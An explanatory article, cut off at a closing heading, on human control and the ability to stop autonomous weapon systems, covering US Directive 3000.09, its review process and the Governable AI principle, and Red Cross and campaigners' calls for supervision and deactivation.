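# Human control and interruptibility requirements for autonomous weapon systems

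## What autonomy, control and interruption mean in a weapon system

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once a person has switched it on, can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. Wyatt's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* calls this the most common definition in the debate, though states have never agreed on one. To "engage" a target is to use force against it, and a "weapon system" includes the launcher, sensors, computers and any radio link as well as the warhead.

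Autonomous weapons were in use before the debate about them began. In 1980, the US Navy first mounted a gun that can find and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. The debate is about whether a person must choose each target or at least watch the weapon at work, and whether anyone must be able to stop an attack that has already begun. The ability to stop such an attack is called interruptibility. Many governments that insist on "human control" do not insist on interruptibility, so it helps to distinguish the two.

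### The steps of an attack

An attack is a sequence of tasks that militaries call a kill chain. A person or machine has to find a possible target, identify it, track it, select it from the other candidates, decide to use force, fire, guide the weapon to the target and assess the damage. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, traces how the United States handed more and more of these tasks to machines, beginning in 1943 with a torpedo that listened for German submarines and steered towards the noise.

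A machine can take over any link in the chain while people keep the rest. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) argue that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless unless the task is specified. They compare a mine with a toaster. Both run on a simple mechanical switch and need no person once they are on, so the difference in danger comes entirely from the task. Autonomy in this sense also has little to do with intelligence, since a crude mine has no supervisor while a very sophisticated aircraft may have a crew monitoring everything it does.

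The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) therefore surveyed the field by function. Its *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) catalogued 381 military systems, about half of them unarmed. Of these, 277 could direct their own movement in some way. At least 154 automated some part of targeting, and only some of those could carry an attack through. A drone may therefore take off, follow a route and land with nobody steering, but still need a person to pick the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses the term "critical functions" for selecting and attacking targets, and under its definition a weapon that only navigates by itself is not an autonomous weapon.

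Selecting a target involves less judgment than the word "select" suggests. Target-recognition software of the kind SIPRI surveyed compares sensor readings with stored signatures, such as a tank's shape and height, a missile's speed or a submarine's sound, and treats a matching object as a target. That software could not tell whether civilians were beside the target. Recognition has since become much more flexible. AeroVironment advertises its *Switchblade 600 Block 2* as able to detect and classify people, vehicles, aircraft and ships, moving or still, but classifying a vehicle is still a different task from judging whether to destroy it.

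Targets can also be selected well away from the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor feeds and picks targets should itself count as a weapon system. On that view, a person could fire every shot by hand and still be working through a list of targets that a weapon system chose.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Specialists already used the term when *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, brought it to a wide public while calling for a ban. With a human in the loop, a robot can select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. With the human out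 of the loop, it does both without any human input.

Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as out of the loop, even if an operator can override it, when supervision is so limited that the operator makes no practical difference. People who use the organisation's three labels often leave out this condition. The Pentagon's categories correspond only roughly to those labels, because its term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons both with and without a supervisor.

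Labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" often describe how a military uses a weapon more than how engineers built it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can fly the whole mission by itself. But according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call to engage or abort, which puts the operator in the loop by choice and procedure. The operator's role can also change during a flight. Operators of earlier Switchblade 600 munitions did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive, when onboard guidance could pursue the chosen target even if the link failed.

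Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, although the Israeli Harpy, which hunts for enemy radars without a supervisor, dates from the early 1990s and arguably fits the American definition. A few more such weapons have appeared since then. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a munition that Ukrainian intelligence described as able to find, select and attack targets without an operator.

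### Five ways to stop an attack

The loop labels indicate whether a person is present, but not what that person can stop or how late they can stop it. An attack can be stopped at five points, each with its own requirements.

| Stopping point | Who acts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to activate | The commander or operator | Knowledge of the weapon, the target and the surroundings; no link to the weapon |
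| Aborting before launch | The operator at the controls | A view of what the system has picked out, and time to object before it fires |
| Waving off in flight | The operator | A working link to the munition, a current picture of the target, and time before impact |
| Switching the system off | A supervisor, by remote command or by hand | A link or physical access, and awareness that something is wrong |
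| Self-termination | Nobody at that moment; designers and users set the rule beforehand | Working sensors or a clock on board; no link |

Refusing to activate a weapon differs from aborting before launch only if time passes between switching the weapon on and firing it. A defensive gun may be active for hours before it shoots, but a munition that starts its search as it leaves the tube is activated and fired at the same moment.

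Self-termination differs from other forms of interruption because no one exercises judgment when it happens. SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint study with the Red Cross, describes rules that make a weapon stop, destroy itself or return to a set area if it malfunctions or strays outside its limits of time and place. Users can adjust these rules before launch. The rules still work if the radio is jammed, though jamming satellite navigation might defeat a limit based on position. However, they cover only situations that someone foresaw. For example, a timer set to end a search after thirty minutes will not stop the weapon if a bus arrives after ten.

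Three weapons show how much the stopping points differ in practice. The US Navy has carried the Phalanx gun since 1980 as a ship's last defence against missiles. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a public fact sheet, says the gun performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft, so about twenty seconds of continuous fire would empty its 1,550-round magazine. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* explains that an operator can turn on the automatic mode when too many missiles are coming in for a person to handle.

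The crew can leave that mode off or shut the gun down, but it cannot call back a shell. Scharre and Horowitz write that supervisors of defensive systems of this kind may be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement but can stop the system from continuing. Because the supervisors are on the same ship or base as the system, they can also cut it off at the hardware level if the software fails or an intruder takes it over.

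A "fire and forget" homing missile such as the American AIM-120 offers less control. Lipton (2023), in the *New York Times*, notes that these weapons generally cannot be recalled, so the pilot can influence the missile only before launch. At long range the pilot never sees the other aircraft and relies on a computer's radar picture, the target's height and speed, and any signal that marks it as a friend. In some modes, Scharre and Horowitz explain, the missile has no data about the particular aircraft at launch. It flies to a point in the sky, turns on its seeker and homes in on whatever fits its target profile. The pilot has to arrange the shot so that only the intended aircraft are in view when the seeker turns on.

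A loitering munition, which circles over an area until it dives on a target and destroys itself, can give its operator much longer to decide whether to attack. The Switchblade 300 stays up for around twenty minutes while its operator uses its camera to look for a target. The operator can cancel an attack until a few seconds before impact, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. Manufacturers advertise most such weapons on similar terms, with the Harpy the well-known exception. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 of them and finds that the standard sales description includes human authorisation of each strike, a two-way link and an "abort/wave-off" capability.

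### Control without interruption, and interruption without control

A pilot who fires an AIM-120 missile cannot interrupt it, but it would be strange to say that the pilot had no control over whom it struck. SIPRI's 2020 study helps explain why. Under its framework, the user needs reasonable certainty about what the weapon will do in that particular place, and must exercise judgment and intent in the particular attack. A user can pursue both by restricting the weapon (its targets, area and running time), by restricting the surroundings (keeping civilians out), or by supervising the weapon and stepping in, which is the only one of the three methods that involves interruption.

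CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine of 1979, shows how limits on a weapon's targets and location can control it without human supervision. It was anchored to the ocean floor, listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo at them without further human oversight. The risk of a mistaken attack was extremely low, according to Work, because there was nothing civilian at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew which waters to avoid. Landmines relied on the same principle, but it failed. No one can supervise a buried mine, so armies used fences and warning signs, which SIPRI judges ineffective at protecting civilians, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. This kind of control is only as good as the user's assumptions about who will turn up after activation, which held for CAPTOR on the deep seabed but not for landmines.

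Work extends the argument into a principle that once a person has deliberately decided on a lawful attack, the weapon may complete the remaining steps alone. His best example is an American bomb that releases 40 submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each submunition finds its own vehicle within seconds. Having people approve every strike would take 40 operators. He warns that a general duty to supervise could drive commanders back to unguided bombs, which harm bystanders more.

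This argument is hard to answer for weapons that strike in seconds, but it weakens as the delay between launch and strike grows. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares two weapons built to destroy air-defence sites. The HARM missile has about four and a half minutes between launch and detonation, while the Harpy can search for two and a half hours. In that time, a commander's knowledge of a road or a village can easily become out of date. SIPRI similarly warns that distance in time and space between the decision and the strike makes the consequences less predictable. It concludes that in most foreseeable combat a person would have to remain at least as a supervisor, for reasons of safety as much as law.

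A stop button does not by itself give an operator control. An operator who sees a symbol on a screen, has five seconds to object and has no picture of the place can interrupt the attack, but has no grounds for doing so and had no say in what the weapon was looking for. SIPRI argues that even a weapon that waits for approval is in effect autonomous, though it appears to be remote-controlled, if a person merely approves its choices without scrutiny. Bode and Watts suspect that sensor-based targeting is already making control over some loitering munitions "more nominal than meaningful". Their suspicion is reasonable but unproven, because they worked from public sources, which contain little about what operators do at the controls.

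### How the question reached governments

By 2009, Work recalls, American weapon designers were asking the Office of the Secretary of Defense how much autonomy it would allow. The Department of Defense answered on November 21, 2012, with Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. *Losing Humanity* had appeared two days earlier, but the timing looks like coincidence because designers had been waiting since 2009. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called the directive the first policy by any country on fully autonomous weapons.

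The directive's stated aim was to reduce failures that could lead to attacks on unintended targets. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that it listed jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure. These are also conditions under which an operator loses the ability to call off a weapon. The directive required that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) has had to remind officials that this standard does not require a human in the loop.

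International talks followed within eighteen months. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in April 2013. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that in November of that year, the 117 states then party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on particular kinds of arms, agreed to hold a meeting of experts in May 2014. Scharre wrote in Just Security that he came away from the first talks with "a strong sense of confusion" about what the participants were discussing. In 2016 the treaty's members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which was still working on a draft text, including definitions, in 2025.

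## United States policy: human judgment without constant supervision

The United States set its own definitions in Directive 3000.09 without waiting for the Geneva talks to agree on any. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security, and no new text was public in early December. The secretary must notify the defense committees in Congress of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Such notices can stay private, so a replacement could already be in force without the public knowing.

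Under the Pentagon's 2023 directive, American forces may use a weapon that nobody can stop after launch. The directive requires human judgment over the use of force but allows people to exercise nearly all of that judgment before launch. Only one of the directive's weapon categories is defined by an operator's ability to stop an attack, and its main effect is to exempt some defensive systems from a high-level review. A separate principle about AI may extend this ability to other weapons, but its wording is unclear.

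### Three definitions

The Department of Defense sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as one formation of enemy tanks or one flight of aircraft, not every tank of a particular model. The weapon can still find and track potential targets on its own, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer into the target.

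Autonomous weapon systems select their own targets. Some are also operator-supervised, meaning they are designed to let operators step in and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has malfunctioned. The word "unacceptable" allows for some damage before the operator reacts. If a gun shoots down one friendly aircraft but stops firing on command before it can hit a second, whether it meets the definition depends on how much damage the Department will accept, and the directive gives no figure.

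The Congressional Research Service treats "semi-autonomous" as equivalent to "human in the loop," a label that fits fire-and-forget missiles poorly. It also contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, although the Pentagon counts supervised weapons as autonomous. A supervised weapon therefore needs the same senior approval as an unsupervised one unless it is exempt.

The Department of Defense's directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand, for example through a wire or with a laser. It also excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles. It would therefore not cover the CAPTOR mine, even though the mine selected and engaged its own targets without supervision.

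### What the clauses on control require

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In an August 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called it "a flexible term" and said that no fixed level suits every context. The appropriate level can differ between weapons, between war at sea and on land, and even between functions of the same weapon.

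"Judgment" is broad too. The research service explains that it means people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with appropriate care and within the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. It does not mean manual control of the weapon. For example, an officer might study a valley, find good reason to think that only enemy armour is there, and launch a munition that selects which tank to attack. The officer has exercised judgment in this sense, even without choosing the tank or being able to call the munition back.

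The Department of Defense wants testing, training and doctrine to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time frame, geographic area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing.

The designer can choose between those two responses. A munition that ends its own attack when it reaches a limit complies with the clause, even without a radio link or a human supervisor. The clause applies only when the weapon cannot stay within its constraints. It does not require the munition to stop if a bus arrives during the search, unless someone made the absence of civilian vehicles a constraint and gave the munition a way to detect them.

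Another clause requires a weapon's controls to give trained operators transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions". This probably means that operators must understand and be able to use whatever controls a weapon has, which for a missile may all be in the cockpit before launch. The clause could also be read as requiring that operators be able to switch off a weapon in flight, but it covers semi-autonomous weapons, and the Department expressly includes fire-and-forget missiles among those. It would make little sense for the clause to forbid weapons that the same document accepts.

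The Pentagon also openly accepts some risk. It wants designers to reduce both the likelihood and the consequences of failures, but it defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. The directive does not require a weapon to stop whenever anything is uncertain, even though such a weapon would be safer for bystanders.

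### Does the Governable principle require an off switch?

The Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the 2023 directive applies them to weapons. The "Governable" principle requires the department to design AI capabilities that can notice and prevent effects nobody intended. It also calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

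Taken at face value, the principle's wording could fairly support a broad reading, in which humans must be able to stop any weapon that uses AI. The principle refers to deployed systems, so a switch that works only in the laboratory cannot satisfy it. "Disengage" suggests breaking off something already under way. The directive also states that the AI in weapons "will be consistent" with the principles, which is the language of an order.

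On a narrow reading, the principle requires some means of deactivating a deployed system but does not specify who uses it or when. Software that detects a fault and ends its own attack would satisfy it, as would a programme office that withdraws a faulty model from every drone in the fleet after a bad strike. The drafting history supports this reading. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed the principle in 2019 in a version that expressly allowed either human or automated deactivation.

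The narrow reading also fits the rest of the directive better. If an operator had to be able to stop every AI weapon in time, all autonomous weapons that use AI would be operator-supervised, and the Department could have said so. This argument is not conclusive, because an operator might be able to switch a weapon off eventually without being able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. But that gap is a reason to doubt that the Governable principle guarantees interruptibility in any sense that would help the people near a target.

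Even on the broad reading, the principle would cover only AI, and a defence official quoted in Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) said that not all autonomous weapons would use AI. The Aegis ship defence system and the Patriot air defence system run on fixed if-then rules, according to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It is unclear whether such code counts as AI. The Pentagon's general definition, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence*, a GAO audit for Congress, covers machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, which could include a good deal of old software.

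The other gap is that the principle covers only "unintended behavior". A munition that finds the right kind of tank inside the right area is behaving as its designers intended. If the crew has just climbed out to surrender, an operator might have good reason to stop the attack even though the weapon has not malfunctioned.

### Senior review and the ways around it

For weapons that the Pentagon regards as more sensitive, the main safeguard is approval by a committee of three officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group from across the Defense Department, including its lawyers and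 testers, advises the officials.

At the first review, the Department of Defense requires officials to verify that the weapon will allow appropriate human judgment, that it will stay within its intended limits or else stop or request operator input, and that its targeting logic and intended use take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need test plans and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they must verify that testing has shown engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, that operators have clear procedures for deactivating functions, and that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment that could cause failures. Neither review requires officials to verify that an operator can abort each attack.

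An approved weapon may need both reviews again if engineers substantially change its algorithms, or if the military wants to use it for different missions, against different targets or in different surroundings. Engineers can build and try out a prototype before any of the senior officials has to approve it, because "formal development" of major programmes begins at a milestone after the early technology work, and tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

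Four kinds of weapon skip senior review and go through ordinary procurement:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target materiel;
- operator-supervised weapons that target materiel in order to defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
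- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of jamming.

"Materiel" means equipment as opposed to people, although equipment such as an attacking aircraft may have people inside it. Human supervision exempts a weapon from senior review only for certain defensive uses. A sentry gun that fired at approaching soldiers would need the review even if an operator could shut it off at any moment, because it targets people. A supervised drone that searched for enemy trucks would also need it, because the drone is attacking rather than defending. An autonomous jammer can be exempt even without a supervisor.

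The military services and agencies, rather than senior officials, normally decide whether a weapon is exempt, and they are responsible for submitting those that need review. The Department of Defense's procurement guidance must require them to document why a weapon is exempt, and they can ask the working group for advice. Homing missiles do not go before the committee unless they also have an autonomous mode, although the Congressional Research Service's statement that the review applies to "covered autonomous and semi-autonomous systems" could suggest otherwise. A service that classifies its weapon as semi-autonomous thus avoids two rounds of scrutiny, which gives it an incentive to favour that label in doubtful cases.

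In cases of "urgent military need", any of the senior officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver clause covers the approvals and the checks that go with them. It does not mention the basic design rules, the general testing requirements or the services' separate duty to conduct legal reviews, so those appear to still apply. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the Pentagon must provide the rationale, a description of the weapon and the expected duration within 30 days, with a classified annex where necessary.

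### Three weapons on the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding which weapons need senior review. A weapon that fits one of the exemptions or falls under an earlier approval goes through ordinary procurement, and any other weapon goes to the senior officials.

The Phalanx gun is an autonomous weapon because, in its automatic mode, it selects and engages incoming missiles by itself. It is also operator-supervised, provided its crew can shut it down before the damage becomes unacceptable. It defends a crewed ship against attacks that leave very little time to respond, and it targets materiel. A new gun of this kind would therefore need no senior review. But the exemption depends on how the Navy uses the gun. The Department of Defense requires commanders to get specific approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions, so a captain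 could not set a similar gun to target people on a beach without that approval.

A homing missile such as the AIM-120 also counts as semi-autonomous, even when it locks on only after launch, if the pilot's tactics maximize the chance that its seeker will find only the chosen aircraft. It is exempt from senior review because a person chose the target, even though nobody can recall the missile. Because the classification depends on tactics as much as hardware, some borderline cases are hard to decide.

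The third weapon is a munition that flies to an area and searches for any tank of a certain model. Its operator has chosen a class of target, which the directive expressly excludes from its definition of a specific target group. The munition picks the individual tank, so it is autonomous. No exemption applies because the munition is used to attack, not to defend, so it needs approval before development and again before fielding.

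Adding a video link and an abort button may make that munition operator-supervised, but it would still need both approvals because it would still hunt for tanks. The link might help persuade the officials that the weapon allows enough human judgment, but the directive does not require a link.

| Weapon | Who or what picks the target | Can a person stop it after launch? | US category | Senior review? |
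|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship defence gun in automatic mode | The gun | The crew can stop further shots, but not shells in the air | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, for defence against materiel |
| Fire-and-forget homing missile | The pilot | Generally not | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Munition that searches for a model of tank, with no link | The munition | No | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| The same munition with a working abort link | The munition | Yes, if the operator has enough time and information | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, twice |

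A missile that nobody can call back faces an easier approval process than a tank-hunting munition that an operator can recall. This is consistent with a policy based mainly on who chose the target rather than on whether the weapon can be interrupted.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

When the Pentagon released the revised directive, Michael Horowitz, then head of its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. That is fair with respect to the central standard. The revision kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the basic distinction between weapons whose targets an operator selects and weapons that select their own.

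The most visible edit removed the word "human" from several definitions. The 2012 text described autonomous weapons as working without intervention by "a human operator", which the 2023 text shortened to "an operator". "Human-supervised" weapons also became "operator-supervised" ones. The operator must still be a human, because the Department of Defense reserves that word for people who run a weapon or platform.

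The 2023 directive also subtly changed whose intentions determine whether an engagement is unintended. The 2012 version, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, defined an unintended engagement as one that damaged people or objects that "human operators did not intend" to target. The 2023 version refers to what "commanders or operators" did not intend. This fits how the directive spreads judgment up the chain of command, since the commander who orders an attack may understand its purpose better than the person at the controls.

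Other changes affect control more directly, some tightening it and others loosening it. The 2012 directive required designers to keep engagements within the intended time frame, and the 2023 version added the geographic area. The revision also brought in the AI principles, including Governable, which did not exist in 2012. But it widened the exemptions for supervised defensive weapons. The earlier text exempted those defending crewed platforms and staffed installations. The new one also covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and networked defences in which the weapon may be some distance from the base it protects. A supervisor of such a weapon may depend on a remote link and be unable to reach the weapon to shut it down by hand. The 2023 version also dropped a specific 2012 rule on what some semi-autonomous weapons may do when communications fail.

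### The argument over "appropriate"

The case for a flexible standard starts with how much autonomous weapons differ. Requiring a person to approve every shot would be reasonable for a drone that circles for half an hour, but it could lead to the loss of a ship that has seconds to stop a dozen missiles. Requiring a working communications link would suit a drone near its base, but a missile that cannot receive commands could never comply. The US government's 2018 paper concludes that no single level of human judgment fits every case.

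Horowitz (2025) applies this reasoning to the phrase "human in the loop", which does not appear in the directive. Horowitz argues that people can take the phrase literally, as requiring someone to oversee the weapon until it strikes, which would rule out homing missiles that militaries have used for decades. The phrase also draws attention away from the commander and toward the person at the console, although the commander may have made the more important decision to use this weapon against this enemy in this place. In this view, humans remain responsible even if the rules don't require a human in the loop.

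Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, and his point with Horowitz about slow supervisors of fast defensive systems supports the same conclusion. Supervision adds more safety to some weapons than to others, so a rule that valued it equally everywhere would be crude. Supporters of the policy add that autonomy can protect civilians. In another 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated target selection and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk of collateral damage. Such weapons might also keep working where jamming has cut off remotely operated ones.

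Scharre and Horowitz both helped shape the policy they defend. They therefore know unusually well what its wording was meant to do, but neither is a neutral judge of how well that wording works.

Human Rights Watch made the main criticisms of the first directive in a 2013 review. It welcomed the policy as a step forward but objected that its terms were ambiguous, that senior officials could override it and that it would lapse after some years unless renewed. The policy also bound only the Department of Defense, not the Central Intelligence Agency. Most seriously, Human Rights Watch doubted that voluntary restraint would last once other countries began fielding fully autonomous weapons.

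Only some of these questions have been settled. The Pentagon renewed the directive rather than letting it lapse, but it still covers only the Department's own organisations. It also still allows waivers, though Congress must now be notified of them. The Congressional Research Service reports that senior officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, and stresses that American policy does not prohibit them. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch had described the 2012 version as, in effect, a moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, but it now seems to have mistaken a review process for a ban.

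Defenders of the directive reasonably argue that its vagueness is deliberate and that other clauses fill it in. Those clauses make real demands, requiring that a weapon respect limits of time and area, pass realistic tests against an enemy trying to fool it, and have trained operators. The examples of ship guns and homing missiles show that no single form of control suits every weapon, but they do not rule out minimum requirements for particular classes. The directive could exempt homing missiles and still require a way to call off any weapon that searches for more than, say, ten minutes. The Pentagon has chosen to settle such questions case by case and in private, and the word "appropriate" gives outsiders very little basis for checking its decisions.

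### What is known about the reviews in practice

Outsiders know very little about how the senior officials have used their power. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed, or is developing, lethal autonomous weapons. Nobody disputes that the country uses the older defensive systems Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which ARI notes can select and engage targets under set conditions. But the public does not know how many newer weapons have gone to the committee, how many it turned down, or what it counted as an appropriate level of judgment.

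Congress requires the secretary of defense to report each year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A Senate committee has also proposed writing "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials in charge of ten military AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

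Those tenets come from a 2021 memo, which the director of the review told NPR was "not a department instruction" and which carries less weight than the directive. The sample was also small, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, the answers on monitoring are relevant to the Governable principle, because nobody can deactivate a system for unintended behaviour unless a person or another part of the system notices it. The directive requires the services to provide for monitoring of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so an official in charge of such a weapon ought to be able to answer questions about how it is monitored.

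The Pentagon's priorities have also shifted, and its January 2026 AI strategy put speed first. The GAO notes that the strategy also redefined Responsible AI to include using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. That month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". In 2023, the division that helps project teams apply the AI principles had authority to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three of those posts, and the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

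## The case for a duty to supervise, intervene and deactivate

Under the Pentagon's directive, commanders and operators can finish exercising their judgment before a weapon is launched. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, wants people to keep some control over the weapon after launch. On this view, armed forces may use an autonomous weapon only if someone can supervise it and stop it in time. Many governments and campaign groups broadly agree, but their texts differ on whether a person must stop the weapon or a timer can.

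### What the Red Cross would ban and limit

The ICRC (2019) told the Geneva talks that human-on-the-loop supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate were "absolute minimum requirements". It reasoned that someone who launches an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where, and knows even less if the surroundings are complex or the weapon can roam widely. A supervisor can make up for some of what the user did not know at launch. The ICRC added that the weapon's design must allow meaningful and timely intervention.

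The organisation adopted a full position in May 2021, which the ICRC (2022) reprinted the following year. It would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon outright: those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target human beings. For all the others, it proposes regulation through "a combination of" four measures:

- limits on the type of target, such as allowing only objects that are military by nature;
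- limits on how long the weapon runs, how large an area it covers and how many strikes it makes, partly so that people can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack;
- limits on the situation, such as allowing use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- requirements for how people and the weapon interact, notably to ensure "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation".

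The reason for the limit on targets is that some lawful targets, unlike tanks and warships, are not military by nature. A bus, for example, is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC uses this example to show the risk of a machine striking some time after a person has approved the target. The soldiers may have got off, so the weapon would hit a civilian bus. A tank is much less likely to stop being a lawful target in that time.

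The ICRC proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people because of a similar worry. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on such people or on civilians. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire anti-personnel versions. Its draft clause would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines. The sentry gun that could pass senior review in Washington would be illegal under the ICRC's rule, even if an operator watched it closely and could switch it off.

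It is less clear whether the ICRC would require every permitted weapon to have a supervisor. A "combination" of measures could mean all four together, or whichever mix suits the weapon. A later legal paper, dated December 2025, reads more like a list of cumulative requirements, but in it the ICRC (2026) calls for supervision, timely intervention and deactivation "or, where necessary, self-destruction or self-neutralization". This alternative makes the requirement easier to meet for a munition that cannot receive commands, but it also means that some weapons could comply by stopping themselves instead of relying on a person to stop them.

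### Meaningful human control

Campaigners usually make the case in terms of "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British disarmament group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Article 36 wanted this control over each individual attack, so a general's approval of a month-long campaign would not count as control over every strike in it. When the ICRC announced its position in 2021, Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* welcomed the call for new law and the proposal for two bans, with regulation of all other autonomous weapons.

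In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes described what the phrase requires. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the aim of the attack, the weapon and the surroundings. People must be able to judge and act in time, and to intervene, and someone must be accountable afterwards.

Human Rights Watch published a similar list in 2020, grouping its components under decisions, technology and operations. It includes the ability to intervene after activation among the technological components, along with reliability, and accepts that no component is enough by itself.

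Stop Killer Robots, formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, puts more weight on knowledge. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), it calls users' "functional understanding" of a weapon a key component of meaningful human control, and argues that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without such control. An officer would presumably need to know what sort of object can set the weapon off and in what conditions it tends to make mistakes, but would not need to read its source code.

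Supporters also insist that the person using the weapon must have this control. *Operationalising human control*, an essay on the military education website Grounded Curiosity, argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use. It concludes that some weapons may have to work at human speed, which is uncomfortable for armies that buy autonomy for speed.

Human Rights Watch's complaint about the Pentagon's "appropriate" also applies to "meaningful". The lists above show what to look for, but they do not specify how much information or how many seconds an operator needs. The ICRC seems less attached to the phrase than the campaigners. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, it wrote that human control should guide a treaty even if the treaty does not list "human control" as a requirement. A treaty could instead set concrete limits on targets, time and area, which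 inspectors and courts would find easier to apply.

### Why an off switch is not enough

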